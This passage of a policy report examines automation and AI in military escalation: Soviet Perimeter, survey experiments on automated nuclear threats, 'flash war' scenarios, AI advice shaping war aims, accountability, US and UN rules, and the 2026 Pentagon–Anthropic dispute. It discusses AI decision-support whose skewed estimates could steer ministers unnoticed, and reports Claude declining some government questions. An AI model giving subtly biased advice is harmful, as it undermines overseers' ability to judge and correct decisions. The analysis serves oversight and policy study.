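Suppose *L* is 40 times *V*, so the threat deters only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the target thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, and no chance of an attack otherwise, it will cross the line. An automated system with a *p* of 10 per cent and a *q* of 1 per cent would deter it. But if false alarms raised *q* to 8 per cent, backing down would reduce the chance of an attack by only 2 percentage points, and the target would cross. An accident-prone system is therefore a poor way to make a rival obey, unless the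 rival can get it switched off by backing down.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand. Once officials activated it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Perimeter was human-machine decision-making because a person still decided whether to launch. Some version of it may still exist.

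Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. The 1983 false alarm that Petrov handled would not have met its criteria, because nothing had exploded. But during a war, a conventional attack on communications could satisfy one of the two criteria, and CSIS warns that a state attacking a rival's networks must avoid blinding the rival in a way that triggers such a system. Russia has continued to look for ways to ensure retaliation. One is Status-6, which Geist and Lohn describe as a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would have to navigate across the ocean on its own because underwater communication is difficult.

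A country could also use automation to get away with aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automated nuclear threats are more convincing than threats carried out by humans in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), published in *International Organization* in 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*. Their survey experiments described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Some respondents read that Putin would give the order, others that an AI system would launch automatically. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement. The researchers chose Russia partly because it had not pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control, whereas several other nuclear powers had done so to some degree.

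In the first survey, of 800 British adults, automation raised the estimated chance of a Russian launch by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Later surveys used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that the threat's credibility rose by more than 13 points among over 1,000 members of the public. Members of Parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down.

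The MPs' answers do not fit the theory well. On average they found the automated threat no more believable than the ordinary one, although its extra credibility was supposed to make people back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in control, and so more cautious. There were 117 MPs, so the nine-point difference amounts to about ten or eleven people. Each also read both versions of the threat, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference.

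A real government would also have to convince its rival that the system existed. It would not want to share the code, in case the rival found a weakness, and it might have reason to bluff if it could gain from an automated threat. Survey respondents did not face this doubt because they were told that the system was on. Automation may therefore be less persuasive in a real crisis, although Schwartz and Horowitz note that even a modest chance that the system exists could worry a rival.

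In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) applies similar reasoning to a naval blockade by autonomous ships that attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. Sacks thinks the blockade is a stable tripwire if the ships work predictably and the approaching side understands the rule. If the ships are unpredictable but the rival believes otherwise, the tripwire is a bluff. If they are reliable but the rival does not know it, the rival has to guess what they will do. If they are unpredictable and the warning has also failed, neither side knows what will happen when a vessel crosses the line. In the island blockade, a published five-kilometre limit might keep an escort captain out, but it would do little to stop a merchant ship that had lost its engines from drifting across the line.

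### Who faces whom

The table applies this material to each pairing of human-only, human-machine and machine-only forces. It shows whether each cell is based on evidence or argument, and most of the evidence is thin.

| Pairing | How each side reads signals | How fast moves follow | Who can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-only v human-only** | People judge intent from words and actions, and often get it wrong (evidence from past crises) | Often hours or days between political decisions (evidence from past crises) | Either government, if its orders reach its forces (evidence from past crises) |
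| **Human-only v human-machine** | Software may filter out subtle gestures before one side's leaders see them (argument) | The side with software can have its next plan ready first (argument) | Either government, though one may trust its software's advice to continue (argument) |
| **Human-machine v human-machine** | People who do not understand the rival's AI probe and strike harder (evidence from one small trial) | Hours or days with real review, minutes with automatic approval (argument) | Leaders on both sides, if their approval is a real decision (argument) |
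| **Human-only v machine-only** | People take an automated threat somewhat more seriously (evidence from surveys), but the machine may miss an offer to back down (argument) | The machine answers at once and people answer later (argument) | People can halt their own side but may have nobody to bargain with (argument) |
| **Human-machine v machine-only** | People may find the machine's moves baffling (evidence from RAND's game) | The automated side can set the pace (evidence from RAND's game) | People can pause, but may lose the initiative (evidence from RAND's game) |
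| **Machine-only v machine-only** | Each system checks the other's acts against preset criteria (argument) | As fast as sensors and weapons allow (argument) | Nobody between moves, unless people have built in a limit or can switch a system off (argument) |

RAND's game fits the fifth row only roughly, because people on both sides kept some decisions and Japan and the United States set some of their defences to automatic. The bottom row is the most relevant to fears of a sudden war, but it has the least evidence. Simulated crises between language models do not supply that evidence, because the models take turns, and League and Dawson still do not know what makes the models escalate.

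### Flash war

A "flash war" is one that automated systems start and widen before people can intervene. In the blockade, the argument would run like this:

1. Both navies let software answer attacks, because each fears that human review would take too long.
2. A fault or a misidentified contact causes one system to fire.
3. The other system detects an attack and fires back, as its rules require.
4. The first system treats the reply as a new attack, and the exchange repeats before either admiral knows how it began.
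5. By the time ministers find out, sailors are dead, and both governments have a reason to continue that did not exist an hour earlier.

The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. Schwartz and Horowitz put the loss at about a trillion dollars in one account and hundreds of billions in another. The comparison has some merit because, as Danzig (2022) observes in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, markets and machines both work fast by reducing reality to a few narrow inputs. A trading program registers a falling price but not the reason for it, and a ship's defences detect an incoming missile but not whether anyone meant to fire it.

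In other ways the comparison is misleading, because a flash war is more dangerous than a flash crash. The market recovered, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, but nobody can undo a nuclear explosion. There is also no authority that can suspend a war between two states the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone.

Physical distance slows escalation. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 200 seconds to cover 60 kilometres, so an attack and a reply take nearly seven minutes. If each exchange multiplied the severity by 1.44, it would have roughly tripled by the time an admiral intervened after 20 minutes. Two programs attacking each other's networks once a second could cause the same increase in three seconds. The argument therefore applies more to cyber and electronic warfare than to ships, as does the general case for speed.

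The argument also depends on what the systems are allowed to shoot at. A close-in gun destroys incoming missiles but does not attack the ship that launched them, so two ships with only such guns cannot start an exchange with each other. The cycle can occur only if at least one side's software is allowed to attack ships, aircraft or territory in return.

CSIS responds that because wars are rare, a system trained on past data should usually classify extra reconnaissance flights as routine rather than as a sign of war. That is reasonable for software that forecasts a rival's intentions, but it does not apply to a weapon that fires whenever something comes within a set distance. CSIS also doubts that any senior leader would hand every decision to an algorithm in a crisis, but a few automated responses at the tactical level could be enough to start a flash war.

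### From an escort's shot to a new war aim

Johnson warns that automating only tactics would not contain AI's strategic effects, partly because of how people behave around the machines. In an article for CSIS, Johnson borrows the American general Charles Krulak's phrase "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose choices on the spot can affect a whole war. Johnson expects that such leaders will have to judge in seconds whether an algorithm is right and, like Hill and Gerras, fears that some will alter its settings without permission. Senior commanders with live data will also be tempted to become "tactical generals" who direct small units from far away. Junior officers would then get less practice at making decisions, but would have to make them alone if an enemy cut the link.

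In the blockade, suppose an escort's guns fire automatically on any unidentified drone within five kilometres. A rival helicopter with a faulty transponder enters that range, the software classifies it as a drone, and the guns kill its two crew. So far this is a tactical error in how the guns were used.

The rival's admiral cannot tell whether a captain or a program fired, and moves missile boats within range of the convoy. The ally's admiral now has less warning of an attack, so he or she switches more escorts to automatic. A missile boat then sinks an escort. The convoy concept no longer works because it depended on the rival not firing first.

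The ministers had wanted to avoid a wider war. But with a ship lost and the public angry, they decide that the island will never be safe while the rival has missile boats, and they order strikes on the boats' home port. No machine has any authority over the war's purpose, but the automatic shot helped create the situation in which the new purpose seems necessary.

Human decisions could have broken this chain at several points. The rival's admiral could have asked for an explanation, and the ministers could have accepted the loss and negotiated. But a human captain could have made the same mistake of firing on the helicopter, as the captain of the *Vincennes* did with an airliner. Automation makes a difference mainly by repeating the risk across many ships. Suppose one wrong shot in five brings a reprisal, and three reprisals in ten lead ministers to change the war's purpose. The chance that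 a single wrong shot leads to such a change is then 6 per cent, and the chance that at least one of ten independent wrong shots does is 46 per cent.

Defenders of automated weapons can reply that limits on target, area and duration, like those that make close-in defence acceptable, would prevent most of this. The limit on targets could depend on how much time there is to decide. A missile at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds, while a drone at 150 kilometres an hour takes two minutes. The guns could fire automatically on fast, low objects and leave anything slower, including helicopters, to the captain.

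The navy could limit the area by publishing the convoy's route and allowing automatic fire only close to the ships. It could limit the duration by switching the guns to automatic only within range of the rival's missiles. If the convoy was within range for 4 hours of a 50-hour voyage, the guns would be on automatic for 8 per cent of the time. The risk of a wrong shot would fall by less than 92 per cent, because the rival's aircraft are most likely to appear during those hours.

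These limits work well against the first step in the chain, and they explain why automatic close-in defence has not made every naval confrontation uncontrollable. They are less reliable once a rival tries to exploit them. Players in Tarraf and colleagues' game often used robotic vehicles as bait, and a rival could send a cheap drone boat at an escort to make it fire and reveal its defences. Commanders may also loosen the limits during a crisis, as the admiral did by putting more escorts on automatic after the helicopter was lost.

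The most useful limit would be a ban on automatic retaliation. Escorts could shoot down whatever was coming at them, but only a person could order an attack on the ship or base that had launched it. This would break the flash-war cycle on the ally's side and give ministers time to consider their aim before the next move. The drawback is that the missile boat could get away or fire again in the meantime. The ally would also need a direct line to the rival's navy so that it could explain why its guns had just killed two people.

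## Who sets the purpose and who answers for it

A ban on automatic retaliation gives ministers time to reconsider their aim, but they may not use that time, or may use it badly. Almost everyone in this debate, including Lacey, leaves the purpose of a war to people. A rule that only people may declare war is not enough to keep that choice with them, because purposes change during a war, and the people who change them depend on advice about the losses and expense each aim would involve.

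### Why an aim rarely stays fixed

The Korean War shows how quickly an aim can change. In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South, and the UN Security Council asked its members to help repel the attack. In September an American landing at Inchon broke the North Korean army. This success led the United States and its allies to take up a larger aim, a unified Korea. China then entered the war and drove them back past Seoul. The losses led the United States to return to a smaller aim, and by mid-1951 it was seeking a ceasefire near the original border.

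Software that kept to the June aim would have stopped at the old border even though the way north was open, while software that kept to the autumn aim would have fought on for unification after China's intervention meant far greater losses. Stopping at the border might have been wiser, since it might have kept China out. A fixed aim is therefore not always worse than a revised one, but somebody still has to judge whether to keep it. Human subordinates can resist a change of aim too. General Douglas MacArthur publicly opposed limiting the war, and President Truman dismissed him in April 1951.

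A commander's intent stays useful when circumstances change because it leaves most things unsaid. Suppose the right action in the blockade depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether an escort has sunk, whether a neutral port has closed and whether the rival has offered talks. These can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty such facts in more than a million, too many for any minister to rank. A one-page intent works because the captain who reads it also knows what the government said last week, what the public will tolerate and which losses would change the argument in cabinet.

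A machine given the same page as a specification must fill the gaps by inference. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about politics and may infer well. A government could test this by writing an intent, inventing 100 situations the intent does not cover, and asking ministers, an admiral and the software separately what should happen in each. If the software matched the ministers as often as the admiral did, the argument from unstated knowledge would be much weaker. But ministers' answers in an exercise may differ from the ones they would give after a real sinking.

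### How advice can change an aim

A machine can influence the purpose of a war without choosing it, because ministers choose between aims partly by the losses they expect. Suppose reopening sea access is worth 60 to them and would bring losses of 40, a net gain of 20. Destroying the rival's missile boats and their base is worth 100 but would actually bring losses of 95, a net gain of 5. Software that counts missiles and ships but omits 40 of losses from later retaliation puts the second aim's losses at 55, so its net gain appears to be 45. The ministers then vote for the wider war, although the software recommended nothing.

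Software with no such omission can still mislead them. Suppose several aims would each cost 100, and the estimates are right on average but typically miss by 20. The lowest of three estimates will be about 83, and the lowest of twenty about 63, because a longer list is more likely to include a large underestimate. (Both figures assume independent, normally distributed errors.) Human staffs make the same mistake, but they rarely have time to estimate the cost of twenty aims. Once ministers prefer an aim, a separate team should therefore estimate its cost again from different data.

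Good estimates can also prevent a war. Leaders have often expected quick victories, and software might show them that a war they are considering would take three years.

### From the battlefield to the war room

Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that research on military AI has concentrated on how states fight and neglected how they decide to go to war. International humanitarian law governs how a war is fought, while the UN Charter governs whether a state may use force.

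They describe two ways AI could affect the second decision. One is automated self-defence, where a machine's response itself starts a war. They cite scenarios by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, including one in which autonomous underwater vehicles escalate partly because one cannot interpret a warning shot. The other is decision support, where software predicts or recommends and leaders decide. This report classes the first as machine-only and the second as human-machine.

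Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", but acknowledge that their proposal remains speculative. Their evidence is that other institutions already use such tools, that states fear falling behind, and that contractors have reportedly tested systems for predicting attacks. This makes it likely that intelligence staffs will use AI, and they already do. It is weaker evidence about cabinet discussions, where secrecy would hide whether AI was used heavily or not at all.

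They also expect people to defer more to language models under the illusion that the models deliberate as people do. Whether current models reason in some sense is disputed, but the warning holds either way. A minister who would cross-examine a general might accept a model's fluent page of analysis because it reads like the product of careful thought.

Leaders may also receive advice from more than one machine. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect different ones to build their own systems and produce competing assessments. They think this would make the advice harder for a leader to understand. Competing assessments could also help, because a president who sees that two of them conflict has a reason to question both. That benefit is lost if officials merge the assessments into one recommendation before the president sees them.

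Other scholars whose work they introduce disagree about how decision support would affect leaders. Karina Vold thinks it could improve their strategic reasoning by offsetting fatigue and by narrowing and ranking the courses of action. Neil Renic thinks it would stop them from developing the moral and political wisdom needed to decide whether to go to war. The planning software that removed negotiation from the admiral's screen was narrowing and ranking the options, so the benefit Vold describes depends on who sets the criteria. Renic's claim resembles the argument that commanders lose skill, and it also lacks long-term evidence.

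### Can anyone answer for a machine's advice?

The argument about responsibility starts from the claim that a government that goes to war owes an explanation to the people who will fight, pay and die. To answer for the decision, someone must be able to give reasons for it and face a penalty that matters to them if those reasons were bad. Engineers can retrain a machine or switch it off, but it holds no office and has no duty to explain the decision to anyone. A person must therefore answer for the decision, and it would be unfair to blame someone who had no real control over it. If machines make the decision but people still take the blame, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

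Erskine and Miller add that leaders may welcome the gap, because they can let themselves "off the moral hook" if they come to see a machine as an agent that can bear responsibility.

The usual reply is that commanders already answer for things they do not fully understand. A captain cannot explain the code in a missile's seeker, and a general cannot know what each of 10,000 soldiers is thinking. Yet international criminal law can hold the general responsible for crimes by those soldiers that he or she should have known about and failed to prevent. On this view, a commander who uses AI answers for the choice to rely on it.

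The reply works well for equipment with a test record. If an interceptor fails dangerously once in 1,000 test firings, a captain who fires 500 accepts about a 39 per cent chance of at least one such failure. The captain can explain why that risk was worth taking, and an inquiry can judge the explanation even if nobody understood the code. Advice that a blockade will end within six weeks has no comparable failure rate, because few blockades resemble one another. A minister who relied on it could only say that the software seemed reliable on other questions.

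Ministers have always relied on intelligence they could not check, but a human adviser's work is easier to examine afterwards than a machine's. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, could read the minutes and question the officials who had written the assessments. Sarah Logan, as summarised by Erskine and Miller, worries that AI will replace such documented deliberation and leave it uncertain how a state reached its conclusion. She proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, which can apportion accountability without complete records.

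Software could in some ways be easier to examine than an official. If a government preserves the exact model, its instructions and its data, investigators can change one input and run it again to see whether the advice changes, which they can't do with an analyst's memory. They would need many runs, because the advice can vary even when the inputs stay the same, and they would learn what the advice depended on but not necessarily why.

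The reply is therefore partly right. Leaders can fairly be held responsible for relying on a system they do not fully understand, if they had grounds to do so and could have decided otherwise. But the reply does not provide those grounds, which are hardest to establish for the largest decisions.

### What states have put in writing

Governments have written far more about weapons than about the decision to fight. The main American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify those levels or require a person to approve every shot.

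It relies instead on testing, limits and senior approval. Weapons must work against opponents who adapt, and must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or get further operator input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles, so the escort's close-in guns would not need this review.

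The rule to stop or ask is sensible when a commander's intent doesn't cover a situation, at least in a single engagement. It would be harder to apply to a campaign, where a convoy that stops halfway because nobody foresaw the situation may be in more danger than one that continues.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, even though automated escalation could be fastest in attacks on networks. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as planning software, so a program that ranked a counter-blockade above negotiation would fall outside the directive however much it influenced the war. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that runs a chain of targeting decisions as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants a more modest update to the definitions.

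A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum makes commanders at every level personally accountable for its obligations on the use of AI. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon about the revision that month, asking how it would protect against the risks of both targeting recommendations from decision-support systems and the weapons themselves (Vincent, 2026).

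The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy moved towards letting suppliers impose fewer restrictions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That standard could apply to all three functions, but it does not reserve any of them for people. The law can forbid a war or a strike without specifying how much of the planning a machine may do.

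Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of states promising to keep people in charge. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. This rules out machine-only launch but not machine advice. Even the Soviet Perimeter system might have complied, because it left the launch to a person.

American planning guidance from the same year goes further by requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the analysis that leaders see, and including the decision to end nuclear use covers part of the war's purpose. But the human in the loop on the analysis could be an officer who checks it carefully or one who forwards it unread. Sixty-one states supported similar wording in a legally non-binding document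 at an international summit on responsible military AI in Seoul in September 2024.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. His report followed in June 2025. Erskine and Miller welcome such steps but find that negotiators have rarely discussed limits on AI in decisions to go to war. Governments are unlikely to want outsiders to regulate their cabinet discussions, and the software involved also has civilian uses.

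On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

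About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so even if each party had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all 128 would accept it is only about 28 per cent. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out.

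| Text or process | Purpose-setting | Concept generation | Tactical employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09 (2023)** | Not covered | Not covered | "Appropriate" human judgment over weapons, but not over cyber capabilities |
| **"Any lawful use" order (January 2026)** | No share reserved for people | No share reserved for people | No share reserved for people |
| **Biden–Xi statement (November 2024)** | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered | Rules out a machine-only launch |
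| **US nuclear planning guidance (2024)** | A human in the loop when the president starts or ends nuclear use | A human in the loop for critical information given to the president | A human in the loop when forces carry out the order |
| **Autonomous-weapons talks (to 2028)** | Not covered | Not covered | Possible rules, binding or not |

Except for nuclear weapons, these texts do not restrict the use of software in concept generation, although that is the stage where it can do most to change a war's purpose without anyone noticing. Domestic constitutions usually establish who may start a war, but not who may draw up the list of options.

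### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, went to court over who may set limits on military AI. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses" and the company objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Hegseth announced on 27 February that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he made the formal determination on 3 March. The war with Iran, in which Maven ran on Claude, began the day after the announcement.

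Both the government and the company can appeal to accountability. An elected government answers for its wars, so it can argue that a company should not be able to veto a lawful operation. The Pentagon told the court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during one. A company answers for what it sells and may know better than its customer where the product fails. The 17 former national security officials who backed Anthropic warned that punishing a supplier for its safeguards would discourage other suppliers from adopting them.

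Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws and won one case. On 27 August a federal court in California rejected the use of a statute on the risk of an "adversary" compromising a system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found unconstitutional retaliation against the company for its public statements.

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled two to one against Anthropic under a broader statute that covers risks from "any person". In the majority's view, the supplier did not need hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought that this statute required malicious intent too. The court cited two problems: researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms, according to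 Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also found that the department had skipped required procedures but that this did no harm, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped a government from asking Claude to compare war aims or draft a campaign. One concerned the machine-only tactical use of weapons, and the other concerned surveillance. But the majority's reasoning extends beyond the contract, because the majority accepted that the way a company trains a model could constrain military operations even if the company cannot touch the model afterwards. Training could equally bias the model's estimates of what an aim would require. An officer notices a refusal at once and can turn to another tool or a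 person, but an estimate that is 20 per cent too low is harder to spot.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. A think tank aligned with President Trump had already filed in support of the Pentagon. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.
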